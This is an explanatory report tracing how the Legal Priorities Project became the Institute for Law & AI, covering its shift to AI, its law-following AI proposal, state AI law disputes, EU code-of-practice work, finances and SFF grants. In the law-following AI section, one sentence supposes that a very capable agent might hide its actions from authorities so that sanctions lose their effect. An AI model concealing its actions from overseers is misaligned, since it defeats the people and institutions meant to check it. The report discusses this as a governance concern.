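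Cecil Abungu was one of the six fellows in the first group, in 2020. He became an LPP research affiliate, and the Legal Priorities Project reports that he then won grants for further work on longtermism, including a fellowship for exceptional students in Africa (the ILINA Fellowship in Nairobi). He returned to speak at the Summer Institute about AI governance from a Global South perspective.

Araújo went on to run a camp in Cusco, Peru, and manage research at the think tank Rethink Priorities. Koessler joined Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI. LPP was careful not to take too much credit for such careers, saying that some people had first met these ideas elsewhere and had used their time at LPP to explore them in depth. Abungu spent a summer in an LPP fellowship before founding his own, though he might have started one without LPP.

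## From the Legal Priorities Project to the Institute for Law & AI, 2023 to 2026

In its review of 2022, dated 2 May 2023 on the EA Forum, LPP announced that it planned to change direction and concentrate on existential risk, especially AI. It was renamed the Institute for Law & AI less than a year later.

### Why LPP narrowed its work

One reason was that the Legal Priorities Project thought recent breakthroughs had greatly shortened "timelines", meaning forecasts of when AI will be powerful enough to transform society. Some of its earlier research, such as the surveys of law professors, was an attempt to build an academic field that would later influence the law. That plan makes sense if there are decades to spare, but if a company might build transformative AI within ten years, the professors' students may not reach senior posts in time.

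LPP's audience of lawyers and officials was also taking AI more seriously after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. LPP saw this as both an opportunity and a danger, because officials who recognised AI's power but did not worry about whether it would do what its makers intended might lock in harmful policies. Researchers were also starting to agree on useful measures, such as safety testing and controls on the computing power needed to train models, so lawyers could now work on how to put particular measures into law.

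LPP reported that openly longtermist work had become harder to promote after FTX collapsed because legal academics and policymakers were less receptive to it. LPP did not cite the loss of a major funder as a reason.

Finally, LPP expected diminishing returns from general work on future generations, because it thought it had already done much to show that protecting them was common sense. This is its least convincing reason. The surveys had found sympathy for future generations, but this had led to few changes in the law, and LPP could equally have moved on to drafting statutes to protect them. The argument from timelines doesn't depend on this point, because AI could deserve priority even if the older work still had plenty to achieve.

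LPP planned to do more work on American law, since it thought an American company was the most likely to build transformative AI if it came soon. It also planned to write more reports for decision-makers, because these could reach them sooner than journal articles, and to start no major new projects on protecting future generations in general. One planned paper would develop Winter's earlier suggestion that existing law might apply to reckless developers. He and Matthijs Maas wanted to find out whether established doctrines, such as the precautionary principle, obliged companies to test large language models for safety.

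LPP narrowed its focus gradually. It was still finishing an internal report on biological risk in 2023. In June of that year, Open Philanthropy made a general support grant to LPP that was partly for work on biological threats, according to Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project — General Support*.

### A new name and mission

The organization was using its new name by early 2024. In a call for summer fellows with a deadline of 16 February that year, LawAI introduced itself as "formerly the Legal Priorities Project". The charity kept its legal name, Legal Priorities, Inc., and still files its tax returns under that name.

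LPP's 2021 fellows had mostly chosen their own topics, but all the topics suggested in the 2024 call were about AI. Fellows could study who should pay for harm caused by AI, which powers American agencies already had over it, or whether the constitutional right to free speech would block attempts to regulate it.

LPP's stated mission had been legal research that "mitigates existential risk and promotes the flourishing of future generations". LawAI's stated aims as AI advances are instead "security, welfare, and the rule of law". The new mission statement mentions neither existential risk nor future generations, so people who reject longtermism can fully support it. That fits LPP's worry about longtermism's reputation. However, LawAI now explains the change differently. It says it explored several problems, became convinced that AI was the most important one for lawyers, and saw a gap in the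 research.

The new wording doesn't show that the founders changed their minds about the long run. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* still listed all four on the staff or the board. In it, Winter wrote that legal decisions in the next few years could plausibly shape humanity's path for decades, a much shorter period than those LPP used to discuss.

Some staff also moved from other subjects to AI. Suzanne Van Arsdale, whom LPP had hired to study dual-use research in biology, became LawAI's research manager. She, Winter and others wrote a paper on compute thresholds, which are rules that apply to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

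### Law-following AI

LawAI's main idea is to design AI agents to refuse illegal actions. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, such as sending emails or moving money. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Winter introduced the idea in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. Tay had earlier taken part in LPP's programmes and started a working group on law and AI.

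Suppose a haulage company tells its agent to speed up deliveries, and the agent finds it could do so by falsifying the drivers' rest records. To follow the law, it would have to notice that there are rules on rest, work out that a false entry would break them, and refuse to make one. It could still look for a faster route.

The usual legal answer is to hold the company liable. LawAI also studies liability, and regards law-following AI as a complement to it. Liability mostly takes effect after the harm, although the fear of paying damages also encourages companies to be careful. That fear is weaker if the owner is hard to identify or too poor to pay. No company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, for example. An AI agent that refused to help create one would prevent the harm, if its designers had made it reliable.

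Liability may be weakest against governments. Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting fellow at LawAI, warned in November 2025 that AI could remove the human constraints on a president's power. A president who wants to break the law today needs officials to help, and some of them will refuse or resign, but AI agents might obey. Law-following agents could also refuse, but only if the president couldn't order changes to how they interpret the law.

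Winter made a similar point to a committee of the European Parliament in July 2025. Speaking about agents that blindly follow orders, he said that "history has shown where blind obedience leads". He also argued that laws are a more legitimate guide for AI than values chosen by a company, because laws come from democratic debate. And when a parliament changes the law, agents designed to follow it can adjust.

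One serious objection to the idea is that law is often unclear, and competent lawyers may disagree about whether a clause in a lease is enforceable. An agent that refused to act whenever there was doubt would be useless to an honest landlord, but ignoring every doubt would protect nobody. LawAI speaks of requiring agents to obey "some set of laws", which leaves room for a compromise. Designers could begin with serious crimes, where the answer is usually clearer, and leave most contract disputes to people.

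Winter's argument about legitimacy also works only where laws are democratic. In a dictatorship, a law-following agent might refuse to help a dissident publish a leaflet, but it might also refuse to help an official torture her if torture was illegal there. Whether the agent did more good than harm would depend on how bad the laws were and whether the government obeyed them. Even in a democracy, legislators may not yet have banned a dangerous new use of AI, so an agent that only followed the law could still do great damage.

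Henry Thompson, an economist and 2025 LawAI fellow, gave a reason to think agents may need less special design. In his simple model, ordinary constraints such as budgets and government sanctions lead agents with alien goals to behave normally. If that is right, better institutions could partly replace better engineering. But a very capable agent might hide its actions from the authorities, and sanctions would then have little effect on it.

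Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extended the idea to treaties in December 2025. A state would find it harder to break a treaty if it relied on agents designed to refuse any breach. Other states would have more reason to trust that state, provided they could check that the agents worked that way.

### The fight over state AI laws

Much of LawAI's other work concerns laws that politicians are already debating. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium of several years on state AI regulation. Its supporters put it in a budget bill, the "Big Beautiful Bill", which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome delaying tactics.

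The Byrd Rule limits this shortcut. A senator can object to any part of a budget bill that doesn't affect federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on them is merely incidental to some other aim. A plain ban on state AI laws would have been easy to challenge, so senators tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. LawAI concluded that the moratorium still had significant problems under the rule.

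Either reading of the provision was a problem for its supporters. If the money was just a pretext for the ban, the provision was open to a Byrd Rule objection, but if the ban was a genuine condition on a grant, states could turn down the money and keep their laws.

LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock published analyses before the Senate voted, and their team briefed congressional staff. LawAI also advised on the broadband funding and on lawsuits states might face. The Senate dropped the moratorium at the start of July. Many senators had political objections to it, so the vote is weak evidence of LawAI's influence.

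The dispute resumed that November, when a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked. LawAI doubted the legal grounds for a proposed federal task force that would sue states, and raised concerns about a plan to withhold grants from states. President Trump later signed an order on the subject. Bullock thought Congress should override narrow categories of state law one at a time and adopt substantive federal rules in exchange.

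### Winter and the European code of practice

LawAI was more directly involved in drafting rules in Europe. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the Act leaves much of the detail to other documents, including a code of practice published in July 2025. Winter advised the European AI Office, which oversees these models, on the legal aspects of drafting the code's safety and security chapter.

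Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and must find another way to show that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. LawAI does not say which passages reflect Winter's advice, so it is hard to judge how much difference he made.

Winter told the European Parliament that the AI Office needed more resources. Meta had reportedly offered one AI researcher €190 million, more than the office's annual budget. LawAI has eased the office's staff shortage slightly: two of its former research scholars joined in 2025, and three more alumni had jobs there lined up for 2026.

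In early 2026, LawAI and the University of Cambridge began publishing a legal commentary on the same part of the Act, with a dozen outside contributors. LawAI has also advised on the code and trained some of the regulator's staff. Few organisations can know the subject better, but a reader who wants a detached assessment of the code will also need other sources.

### Radical optionality

LawAI's theme for 2026 was "radical optionality". Governments may hold back useful technology if they regulate AI too early, and may lose control of it if they wait too long, so LawAI wants them to prepare so that they can act quickly once they know more. For example, a government could give regulators the power to demand information from AI companies before deciding what the companies should be allowed to do. LawAI staff also helped write a 2025 report on how the American government could bring in technical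 experts during a national security crisis involving AI.

Such preparations can be supported as insurance by people who think AI is mostly harmless and as a first step by people who expect a catastrophe. But keeping options open requires companies to spend money answering regulators' questions, and some choices may disappear while governments are still learning. For example, a government cannot recall a dangerous model once people around the world have copied it.

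There is also some tension with Rozenshtein's warning, because the powers that would let a government respond quickly to an AI emergency could help a president who wanted to abuse them. Law-following AI might reduce this danger if the government's own AI agents refused illegal orders.

LawAI also planned to expand a programme on the use of AI in government and to hold its second workshop on law-following AI in June 2026.

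### Staff, spending and donors

LawAI is now far larger than LPP ever was. Its staff grew from 20 to 28 in 2025, and it expected to grow by another 50% in 2026. LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, about 71% of it on staff. At that rate, SFF's first grant to LPP would have covered less than three weeks of LawAI's spending.

LawAI received 6,089 fellowship applications in 2025, compared with 638 in 2024. The 2025 total appears to include a new winter programme, but the summer fellowship alone received 4,971 applications, almost eight times the 2024 figure.

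Most of the growth in income came in 2024.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 | $225,945 |
| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 | $6,023,466 |

These figures come from the tax filings on ProPublica. For 2025, LawAI's annual report gives its spending but not its income. The money left over from 2024 could have paid for all of LawAI's 2025 spending, unless donors had reserved some of it for later years or particular projects.

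It is hard to tell who gave most of this money. Grantable, a website that compiles tax data, lists a payment of $4,974,689 from the National Philanthropic Trust in 2024, equal to almost two thirds of that year's donations. The trust runs donor-advised funds, so the money originally came from one or more of its clients.

Open Philanthropy is one possible source of the money. The trust also paid LPP $34,000 in 2023, exactly the amount of Open Philanthropy's grant that year for research on litigation in South Asia. But many donors use the trust, and one matching figure is weak evidence for the source of a payment almost 150 times as large.

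The other 2024 donations that Grantable lists are much smaller. Vanguard Charitable, another provider of donor-advised funds, gave $245,000, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, gave $15,000. The list is incomplete, since it doesn't identify any of Tallinn's grants to LPP. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends LawAI to donors, citing its combination of research and practical policy advice.

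### SFF's legal grants after 2023

As of November 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed no grant to LPP or LawAI in its main rounds for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The fund doesn't name unsuccessful applicants, so it is unclear whether LawAI applied. LawAI had less need to apply after its income rose in 2024.

If LawAI did apply in 2024 or 2025, it probably wasn't close to getting a grant. After each of those rounds, SFF worked out which charities would have received more if the budget had been larger. Legal Priorities, Inc. appears in neither SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) nor its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The lists leave out some small amounts, but the 2025 list covers a budget increase of up to $15 million.

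SFF did not lose interest in law. It recommended grants to three other legal groups working on AI risk.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | $278,000 | $150,000 | $1,012,000 |
| Legal Safety Lab | $29,000 | $101,000 | $771,000 |
| Center for Law and AI Risk | $134,000 | None listed | None listed |

These grants total almost $2.5 million, including $312,000 in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the group raises money from other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) presents these pledges as a way to make grantees less dependent on SFF. LASST's 2026 total also includes $553,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy. The amounts were larger that year partly because the round was worth $63.64 million,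 compared with $19.86 million in 2024.

LASST's work is more adversarial than LawAI's. LASST is an advocacy group that uses the law to press for safer technology, whereas LawAI mainly publishes analysis and advises officials. LPP had once hoped to support litigation itself. Legal Safety Lab, now a Dutch foundation, received its 2024 grant through LASST, so the two probably have similar aims. The Center for Law and AI Risk encourages legal scholars to study dangers from AI, which is closer to LawAI's academic work.

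The 2024 round also gave some sign of how widely Recommenders supported each group. SFF had divided the Recommenders into a main track and two smaller ones, for fairness and freedom. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists nearly all of LASST's money under the main track. The Center for Law and AI Risk got less than LASST, but $52,000 of its $134,000 came from the freedom track.

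SFF has also supported the ILINA Program, which has roots in LPP and grew out of Cecil Abungu's fellowship in Nairobi. SFF recommended $369,000 for the program in 2025 and up to $580,000 in 2026. Together, the two grants total more than Tallinn gave LPP.
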